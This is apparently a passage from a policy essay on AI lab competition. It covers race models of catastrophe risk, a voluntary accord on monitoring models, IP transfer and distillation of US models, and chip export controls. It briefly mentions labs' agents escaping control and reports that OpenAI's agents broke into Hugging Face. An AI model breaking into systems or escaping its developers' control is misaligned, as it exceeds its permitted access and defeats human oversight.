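The effect of the number of labs depends most on where the danger is assumed to come from. In the main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so adding a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous. Gan therefore tries another version, in which each lab adds its own fixed hazard. The hurdle is then 3*r* + 3*k*(1 − 1/*N*)*p*. With the other figures unchanged, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five.

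A fourth or fifth lab would therefore make each lab slightly more careful, because each still takes into account the same fraction of the danger it creates but has less to gain from a small head start. Total risk nevertheless rises in every case Gan calculates, because more labs are creating danger.

A different assumption can make two labs the worst case. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models firms that each choose how tightly to restrict a technology, where the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted version. A firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's causes all the extra danger, however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins. When the prize is small compared with the harm, the pressure to loosen restrictions is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*²,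 where *N* is the number of firms. This expression equals 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four.

In Polborn's model, the firm that values winning most sets the pace, and the others match it. Removing a moderate competitor could therefore make the race worse, while removing the most reckless one would help. If B is the reckless lab and C is careful, a merged A and C would still match B's pace.

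Gan and Polborn agree that one firm is safer than two, but they disagree about the effect of adding a third and fourth. That effect depends on whether each lab adds a danger of its own or the least safe lab determines the danger for everyone. AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Each lab's agents might escape its control, and criminals may use whichever lab has the weakest safeguards.

### One lab's restraint, open publication and the White House accord

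If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs too, from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring, but it contradicts the claim that one lab's restraint makes no difference.

Most of the improvement doesn't require any response from the rivals. If they stayed at 50%, the chance would still fall to about 61%, because the careful lab would no longer add much danger itself. This holds only if each lab is a separate source of danger. If the only danger is the arrival of a certain capability, whoever builds it, A's restraint only delays it by the 2 months worked out earlier.

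Gan also finds that rivals are more likely to match restraint when there are fewer of them. With *N* labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. That threshold is zero with two labs, so the rival always slows a little. It is 3 with three labs and 8 with four, and rivals speed up if the ratio is below it. A's managers would therefore have a weaker excuse if B were their only rival, even if B were just as close.

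Open publication could end the race without reducing the number of labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them equally, and none could get ahead. Gan shows that the labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely, and they would have a reason to keep their best findings private. Published findings would also reach foreign labs, which Gan's model leaves out, and people who might misuse them.

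Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow the race. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this voluntary agreement on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor their AI models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each lab in the model gains as much as before from going faster.

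It could still reduce the danger by making the labs spend more on safety. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75%. That is about the same improvement as going from three labs to two. If the labs followed a common rule on speed with the same safety spending, the chance would be about 4%.

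### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, which must each choose between spending on speed and on safety. The more firms share the pool, the more of it they spend on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

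They also find that firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI only below a critical market size, but still race above it, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Every firm is then using the "no difference" argument to join a race that none of them should want.

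Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make a catastrophe less likely because firms spend some of them on safety, while in a crowded market they make it more likely. So limiting computing power could increase the risk of catastrophe after mergers leave few firms in the market.

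This model suits mergers better than Gan's does. If lab A bought lab B, it would get B's chips and engineers, so fewer labs would hold the same total resources. Gan's model fits a newcomer that brings new money. It fits a lab's closure less well, because the lab's staff and chips would probably go to its rivals.

The two models also lead to the same conclusion about commitments. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm can convincingly promise to move more cautiously, its rivals should slow down as well. They also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because it could make private firms more careful. If they are right, adding a competitor can sometimes reduce the danger, provided it isn't trying to win.

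### Evidence from biology and banking

Biologists racing to publish seem to take less care. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores their quality objectively. They used facts known before the work began to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Structures in the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those in the 10th. Scientists also finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

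Work on promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. To check, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as proteins became more promising, as it should if competition is the cause. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who were told that a project was more competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

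Other researchers later redid many of the rushed structures, and the final quality mostly recovered. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. Society might not get the same chance to correct a badly rushed AI system. The study compares more and less competitive projects, so it gives little guidance on whether two rivals are safer than five.

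A study of banking comes closer to testing that. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used a rule for American national banks in the late nineteenth century. Founding a bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. The rule applied only to new banks, so when a census put a town just above that threshold, new competitors faced a higher barrier to entry while existing banks' requirements stayed the same.

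Most of these towns had only one or two banks. Carlson and colleagues report in an earlier draft that over the next ten years, the protected banks' lending grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less than that of similar banks just below the line, against average growth of about 27%. The protected banks kept more capital in reserve, and their failure rate was around 5 percentage points lower. But their towns had lower farm output per person and less investment in manufacturing.

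The protected banks slowed their lending as soon as the census came out, before any change in the number of competitors. The difference also appeared in towns where that number stayed the same all decade. The threat of a newcomer was enough to make a bank take more risk. A regulator who counts only existing AI labs may therefore miss much of the pressure on them.

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the banking data and found that the results mostly held up but were somewhat sensitive to the choice of towns and control variables. Carlson and colleagues cite evidence from the 1930s that competition from large, diversified banks made local banks more likely to survive, but also evidence from later deregulation that competition increased risk. Deposit insurance and bailouts make the modern cases harder to interpret, but the nineteenth-century banks had neither.

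Both the biologists and the banks suffered some of the harm from their own carelessness, and competition still made them less careful. This evidence supports the basic mechanism in these models, but it can't confirm numbers such as Gan's 53% for two labs, since neither field involved a disaster that would destroy every competitor at once.

### The market in 2026

Most counts put three companies at the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in 2026 of "three Frontier Labs", which fits the near tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Epoch AI's general index. The Artificial Analysis index could support a count of two, because Google was well behind the other two in October, or four, because Moonshot was not far behind Google. A company that says it has few or many rivals should therefore explain how far behind a lab must be to no longer count as a rival.

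Newcomers can catch up with the leading labs, but it takes a great deal of money. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and leading labs now need far larger data centres. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It raised more than $12 billion by the end of 2024 and built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which Artificial Analysis then ranked first. So a rich enough newcomer could become a serious rival in about two years.

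Money isn't always enough to keep up. Meta fell behind in 2025 even though it was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment. It then paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new AI lab.

Training a model slightly behind the frontier costs much less than advancing the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research. Open-weight models lower the cost further, since a company can start from a model a few months behind the best without training one itself. The market for models slightly behind the frontier is therefore much less concentrated than the market at the frontier. Even if three labs agreed to stop advancing the frontier, the open-weight models already released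 would remain available.

Open-weight models could also make the race at the front either calmer or more intense. If customers are happy with a free model, the prize for being first shrinks. When Gan halves the prize's share of the labs' value, three labs use about 8% of their computing for research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. But if free models take all the business except at the very front, a few months' lead is worth more. When the importance of a head start is doubled, the labs use the maximum 95% of their computing for research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. Labs' prices and profits would help show which effect is stronger. If a lab loses most of its customers once an open model catches up, it has more reason to race.

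### What concentration costs

A market with one or two labs gives the people who run them a lot of power. If AI can do most valuable work, a single company could decide who can use it, at what price and for what purposes. The models above mostly leave this out. Gan omits both customers' benefits and harm to the public, so even the "common rule" sets only the speed that is best for the labs. A monopolist might move slowly enough to protect its own value but still much too fast for everyone else.

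Companies may also use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. This risk is a reason to judge a merger or licensing scheme by whether it changes how fast the remaining labs develop AI. Agreements between labs raise similar questions under competition law.

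Rivals can also catch each other's mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Researchers who disagree with their employer can leave for another lab or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A monopolist's staff would have fewer ways to act on their doubts. In banking, one study cited by Carlson and colleagues found fewer failures in monopolised markets but attributed this to a lack of market discipline, which also made the banks less efficient.

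Buying B would have some of these drawbacks, and A still wouldn't have time for its 6-month repair, because C would be only 4 months behind. A would also have taken over the lab best placed to tell outsiders whether the repair worked.

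## Deciding whether to give up intellectual property because a rival would

Companies also use the "someone else will do it anyway" argument to justify handing over technology. A large buyer offers access to its market on condition that the seller shares its know-how, and each seller fears that if it refuses, another will accept. That fear is often justified, but sellers can all end up worse off if they act on it. AI labs face a looser version of this problem, because a rival can pay to use their models and then train its own on the answers.

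### Two suppliers and one large buyer

Suppose a national railway wants high-speed trains, and only two foreign companies make them. The railway asks each company to teach a local factory how to build the trains. The table shows one supplier's profit, in invented units, minus any later losses if the local factory becomes a competitor.

| | The other supplier refuses | The other supplier transfers |
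|---|---|---|
| This supplier refuses | 5 | 0 |
| This supplier transfers | 8 | 2 |

If both suppliers refuse to transfer their technology, the railway has to buy finished trains, and the suppliers split the order for a payoff of 5 each. If only one transfers its technology, it wins the whole order. If both transfer, they split the order on worse terms and face a new competitor, so each gets a payoff of 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each supplier does better by transferring whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither transferred.

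A supplier in this position can truthfully say that its rival would have made the deal. But fear of the rival isn't its only reason, because it would have made the deal even if the rival had refused. Transferring alone is worth 8 to the supplier, while refusing alongside its rival is worth 5. If transferring alone were worth only 4, the supplier would prefer that both refuse, and would transfer only out of fear that its rival would. A board can tell these situations apart by asking whether the company would still want the deal if its rival were certain to turn it down.

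A sole supplier can't argue that a rival would transfer the intellectual property anyway. It would earn 10 by selling all the finished trains itself and 8 by transferring, so it refuses as long as the railway can't do without the trains. If the railway would rather wait and develop its own, the supplier could earn nothing by refusing, so it might transfer even without a rival.

If a law stops both suppliers from transferring their intellectual property, each gets 5, so both should welcome it. To deter both, the penalty has to be more than 3, which is what a supplier gains by transferring while the other refuses. With a penalty of 2.5, one would still transfer and the other would refuse.

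A third supplier in a country without such a law would transfer the technology, take the order and earn 8. The other two would get nothing, and the railway would have the technology anyway. In export law, this is the question of *foreign availability*, meaning whether the buyer can get a comparable item from a source the control does not reach. Availability is often a matter of degree. If the third supplier can fill only part of the order and the railway buys the rest as finished trains, the other two still do better than the 2 they would get by both transferring, provided the outsider takes less than 60% of the order. A company that opposes a ban on these grounds should therefore say how much the outsider could deliver, how soon, and how good it would be.

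Even without a law, suppliers may also refuse to transfer their intellectual property if they expect many more orders. Suppose that once either supplier transfers it, both do so on every later order. Each supplier then does better by refusing if each order matters to it at least half as much as the one before. A buyer can get around this by putting most of what it needs into one large order.

### Trains and cars in China

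In 2004, China's railway ministry invited bids for about 200 high-speed trains at once. Alstom of France won an order for 60, worth €620 million. It agreed to supply 3 complete trains and 6 in kits, while its Chinese partner built the other 51, according to Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006). Siemens of Germany reportedly asked about €390 million for its technology, refused to lower the price, and won nothing. Siemens' *Velaro CN high-speed trains for China Railway (CR)* records a contract for 60 faster trains in November 2005, reportedly after the company had cut its technology price to about €80 million.

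According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), Alstom and Siemens signed away some of their core technology to China CNR, a state-owned train maker. CNR later merged with China's other big state-owned train maker to form CRRC, the world's largest. In 2011 the Chinese government began a drive to win high-speed rail contracts abroad, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). *Heading Off Track* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of Chinese industrial policy, calls that policy especially damaging in this industry because only a few companies can afford the research. It also reports that China gave CRRC and other domestic firms huge subsidies, so transferred technology can't be the only reason for CRRC's rise.

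Some of these deals kept bringing in revenue. TerraDaily's *Siemens unveils 750 mln euro Chinese train contract* reported that Siemens later won another Chinese train contract, worth €750 million. The Canadian company Bombardier owned half of a Chinese venture that won an order for 80 high-speed trains and, later, a contract worth 2.45 billion yuan ($357 million) to maintain 71 trains it had built. These figures are revenue, so they don't show whether the companies would have earned more by refusing. Chinese competition was also slow to reach the suppliers' home markets. When the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in February 2019, more than 14 years after the first deals, it still thought Chinese makers were unlikely to enter Europe's high-speed market in the foreseeable future.

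China also required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese ones. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the Chinese partners learned. Chinese cars were improving for many reasons, so the researchers checked whether each Chinese partner's own models became good at the same things as its foreign partner's. They did, but the ownership link explained only 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese partners' models between 2001 and 2014, relative to models from Chinese companies without a foreign partner.

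Much of the knowledge moved through workers who changed jobs and through shared parts suppliers, and some of it would probably have spread without the rule. An earlier draft of *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023) estimated that, compared with unrestricted foreign investment, the rule had raised profits on the partners' own models by only about 1% to 3.5% between 2007 and 2014.

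The foreign companies did well for a long time. General Motors earned around $2 billion a year from its Chinese joint ventures for much of the 2010s. In December 2024 it announced more than $5 billion in charges on those ventures, after Chinese brands took many of its customers. The most successful of these brands, BYD, was never GM's partner, so GM could not have protected itself from BYD by refusing a joint venture.

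A supplier's managers may be right that a technology transfer is profitable, and their government may still be right to forbid it, because a deal can benefit a company and harm its country. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) built a model of the world economy in which companies own "technology capital", know-how they can use in many places at once. The model fitted real investment flows much better once it included China's exchange of market access for technology. In the model, China gained a great deal and the countries that invested there lost. In *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, Prescott (2015) adds that the exchange reduces investment in new technology worldwide in the long term.

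### How selling a model gives rivals a teacher

Anthropic and OpenAI aren't handing over blueprints in return for entering China. They sell access to their models elsewhere, and rivals get in among the customers. Distillation then works like this:

1. A developer collects a large set of questions, such as programming tasks or maths problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
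3. It throws out the poor answers.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Some projects need only a few thousand answers from another model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

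Companies work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers negligible. The same article estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully.

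Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million output tokens, so even 400 billion tokens would cost only $20 million. A leading lab could easily do without that income, but it can't always tell the copiers from its honest customers, whose business it needs.

A lab that releases a model's weights gives away much more. Anyone can alter the model and build products on it. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which paid services usually hide, and use those probabilities for a more exact form of distillation. The lab can't monitor what people do with their copies or take them back.

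### What a student can't copy

Early models trained on another model's answers mostly learned its style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked their output, but the models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

Distillation has improved since then, but small models trained this way still perform much worse than the original. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

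Copying answers also doesn't replace computing power. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to the best models' general ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Many Chinese labs face a gap of about ten times. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

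The best models improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from which attempts succeed. A student cannot copy this practice from its teacher either. It has to make its own attempts, and its developer has to build the problems and pay for the computing. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that most of the large gains come from this stage and that distilled answers mainly provide a quicker start. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason without that start, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that distils other companies' models, so he knows the method first-hand but has some interest in defending it.

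Distillation probably helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little experience. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, cites a physics test on which American labs are far ahead. He thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. But a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus model, and Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation inside the company.

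### The American accusation and the Chinese replies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a security advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe resellers called "transfer stations" that get around the labs' regional limits, and teams of developers who share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

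Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which might explain some of the entries.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials first made this accusation in July, a Moonshot employee pointed out that K3 had come out only two weeks after Fable went public, and joked about building such a model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model, though it might be enough to add some examples near the end of training. Lambert thinks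 Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

The Chinese government denied the accusations and defended distillation. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) called the claims about K3 baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" the day after the advisory came out. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

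The ministry is right that copying goes both ways. Fortune reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing systems without permission. American companies are also divided. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying. Neither Nvidia nor Meta is neutral, because Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind and Meta distils models itself.

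People also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In the Reuters report, a US official says Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The evidence fits the second view better. A several-fold saving in computing is valuable, but developers still have to run the reinforcement learning, and Chinese labs have published good work on that.

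A better test would be a long period in which no lab sold its strongest model to the public. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview didn't create such a period, because anyone who wanted a teacher model could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Withhold, delay, restrict or release

A lab that withholds a model is in the same position as the supplier that refuses to transfer its intellectual property. If lab A in the invented case withholds its next model, lab D waits only 2 months before B can sell it access to an equally good model to learn from. If A and B both withhold their models, D waits 4 months for C's. If all three do, D has to reach that level by itself, which might take longer than the 8 months it takes now if it has been learning from their models.

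A has several choices between keeping a model secret and giving it away.

| Choice | What A gives up | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold: only A's own staff use the model | All sales of the model | Another lab sells access to an equally strong one |
| Delay: A releases the model after a set time | Early sales, and perhaps some customers | The date arrives and A hasn't finished the work it wanted the time for |
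| Restrict: A sells only to checked customers or through its own apps | Some customers, and some convenience for the rest | Linked accounts send huge numbers of similar requests, or a rival suddenly improves at the skills they targeted |
| Release through a public service | Control over who learns from the answers | Rivals match the model on private tests within weeks, and customers leave |
| Release the weights | Any chance of taking the model back | Altered copies without safeguards spread, or rivals take the customers A hoped to win |

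Restricting access is the way to slow copying with the fewest drawbacks, but some copiers still get through. Anthropic's regional limits didn't stop the 24,000 accounts. The three American agencies advise labs to watch for accounts that go straight to maximum use, and to share what they find with each other. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, which is riskier, because a lab that suspects the wrong customer would secretly sell worse answers to an honest business.

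A could close its API and offer the model only through its own apps. Interconnects doubts that any leading lab will do this soon, because API sales are too important to the business. It also points out that distillation is much harder to block than chip shipments.

Even a complete cut-off might not hold rivals back for long. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some Chinese labs, mostly the independent ones, since the big technology companies have plenty of their own data. That may still be enough for A. If A wants 6 months for a repair, it should ask whether restrictions would delay D that long, and whether B and C would adopt them too.

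"B will publish its weights anyway" is a particularly weak reason for A to publish first. A can't undo the release if its prediction is wrong. If A waits and B does publish, A can follow the next day, losing only the attention and users that come with being first.

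## Judging whether export controls weaken the argument

Export controls affect two claims: a chip maker's claim that if it doesn't sell to China, Huawei will, and an AI lab's claim that if it slows down, China will pass it. In late 2026 the chip maker's claim is mostly wrong, because Huawei can't make nearly enough good chips to replace the ones Nvidia could sell. Controls weaken the lab's claim too, since a Chinese lab with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, but they don't slow an American rival that is 2 months behind.

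### The rules in December 2026

American rules now restrict China's access to finished chips, rented computing, and the parts and machines it needs to make its own chips.

- Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell chips to China. It can sell some chips from its older Hopper generation, but only under licence.
- Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a lot of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.
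- The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters.
- It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as those of TSMC in Taiwan.
- Older rules restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

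Data centres that already rented large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled some models' weights.

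Congress may go further. McGuire predicted on December 5, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), that Congress would pass three more measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China any of its immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns on silicon.

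### How American law tests a seller's excuse

American export law already has a procedure for sellers who think a control is pointless. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, a company can ask the government to lift a control, or to approve a licence it has refused, on the grounds that the buyer can get the item elsewhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the evidence has to establish four things:

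1. The country can actually get the item, either because somebody makes it there or because another country will sell it.
2. The source is outside the United States.
3. The foreign item is of comparable quality. It has to be similar in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.
4. There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.

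These are good questions to ask about any claim that someone else will sell the product. The rules call for specific evidence, such as sales receipts, production figures, samples, manuals and eyewitness reports, and sellers usually need several kinds for each point. Showing that Huawei also makes chips would satisfy the first point and perhaps the second.

For a country such as China, the rules define "enough" as the amount that meets its military needs, which could make the legal test easier to pass than the ordinary version of the argument. If the Chinese army only wants to run existing software, a few thousand Huawei chips might be enough, even though they would replace very little of what Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies. China needs far more chips if its military potential includes training frontier models. A seller that relies on the test should say which military use it means.

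Even if a seller proves its case, the government may not lift the control. The president can keep it in place for 6 months, and for up to 12 months more, if lifting it would harm national security. During that time the government must negotiate with the rival product's country of origin to stop the supply. If the talks fail, the control ends. If the rival were Huawei, Washington would have to ask Beijing to stop a Chinese company from selling to Chinese customers. The rules are also outdated, as their list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now American allies in NATO. They apply only to controls imposed for national security, so the government can keep a control for foreign policy reasons regardless of the test's result.

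Sellers have sometimes convinced the government that buyers could get comparable equipment elsewhere. In 2015 the Commerce Department found that China could get plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, without buying American ones. The trade group SEMI had submitted evidence that a Chinese company, AMEC, was making comparable machines in sufficient numbers. But the finding covered only etching. China still had no comparable source of the best lithography machines, and from 2022 the United States restricted many kinds of equipment for China's most advanced chip factories.

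### How much of a refused sale others replace

The legal test gives a yes or a no, but other sellers usually replace only part of what one seller withholds. Suppose Chinese buyers get 1,000 units of computing power a year from many sellers, and one of them withholds 30 units. The price rises until other sellers supply some of the missing 30 and buyers do without the rest.

The split depends on how strongly each side reacts to the price. The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The *elasticity of supply* is the percentage by which the other sellers increase their output. Taking both as positive numbers:

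part not replaced = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If demand elasticity is 0.5 and supply elasticity is 1, a 2% price rise closes the gap between supply and demand. Other sellers supply 20 more units and buyers buy 10 fewer, so one third of the withheld supply is not replaced. If supply elasticity is only 0.25, the price has to rise by 4%. Other sellers supply 10 more units and buyers buy 20 fewer, so two thirds is not replaced.

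Withholding makes no difference only if the other sellers can expand without limit at today's price, or if buyers will pay whatever it takes to keep the same amount. Neither is likely for AI chips. The formula also applies only to a small seller. If the seller supplied half the market, the others would have only half as much output to expand from. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, half of a small cut would then go unreplaced, instead of a third.

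Elasticities are hard to measure in such a young market, so in practice people have to argue about them from what factories can do. Three things are easy to get wrong:

- The units should be computing power rather than chips, because two weak chips may not replace one strong one.
- The "other sellers" include smugglers and foreign data centres, which can sometimes expand faster than a chip factory.
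- Supply elasticity grows with time. A factory that can't make one more chip this year may double its output in three years, so a seller's excuse can be false now and become partly true later.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Measured in H100-equivalents, the amount of computing that one H100 provides, Huawei's estimated output for the year is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range.

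Huawei can't make more chips mainly because it lacks memory. About a third of its 1.5 million chips for 2026 use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of the chips use slower memory, which suits only some tasks, and only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

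China's main memory maker, CXMT, is projected to expand its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But more memory alone won't close the gap with Nvidia, because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best lithography machines. SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Chinese suppliers will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives a total advantage that falls only from about 200 times to about 100.

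Other forecasts point in the same direction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans to project that the gap between their best chips would grow from 5 times to 17 times by 2027. Huawei has since sped up its plans, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for this and still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

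Nvidia's licensed sales to China are a better comparison for the seller's claim than its worldwide output, though, because Nvidia would sell only part of that output to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips in the three months to October 25, 2026. If these were H200s, the best Hopper chips, at around $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so in computing power, these sales equaled more than a third of what Huawei makes in three months. To replace them, Huawei would have to raise its output by more than a third just as its foreign memory runs out. For 2026, a supply elasticity of 0.25 therefore looks more realistic than 1, and even 0.25 may be too high.

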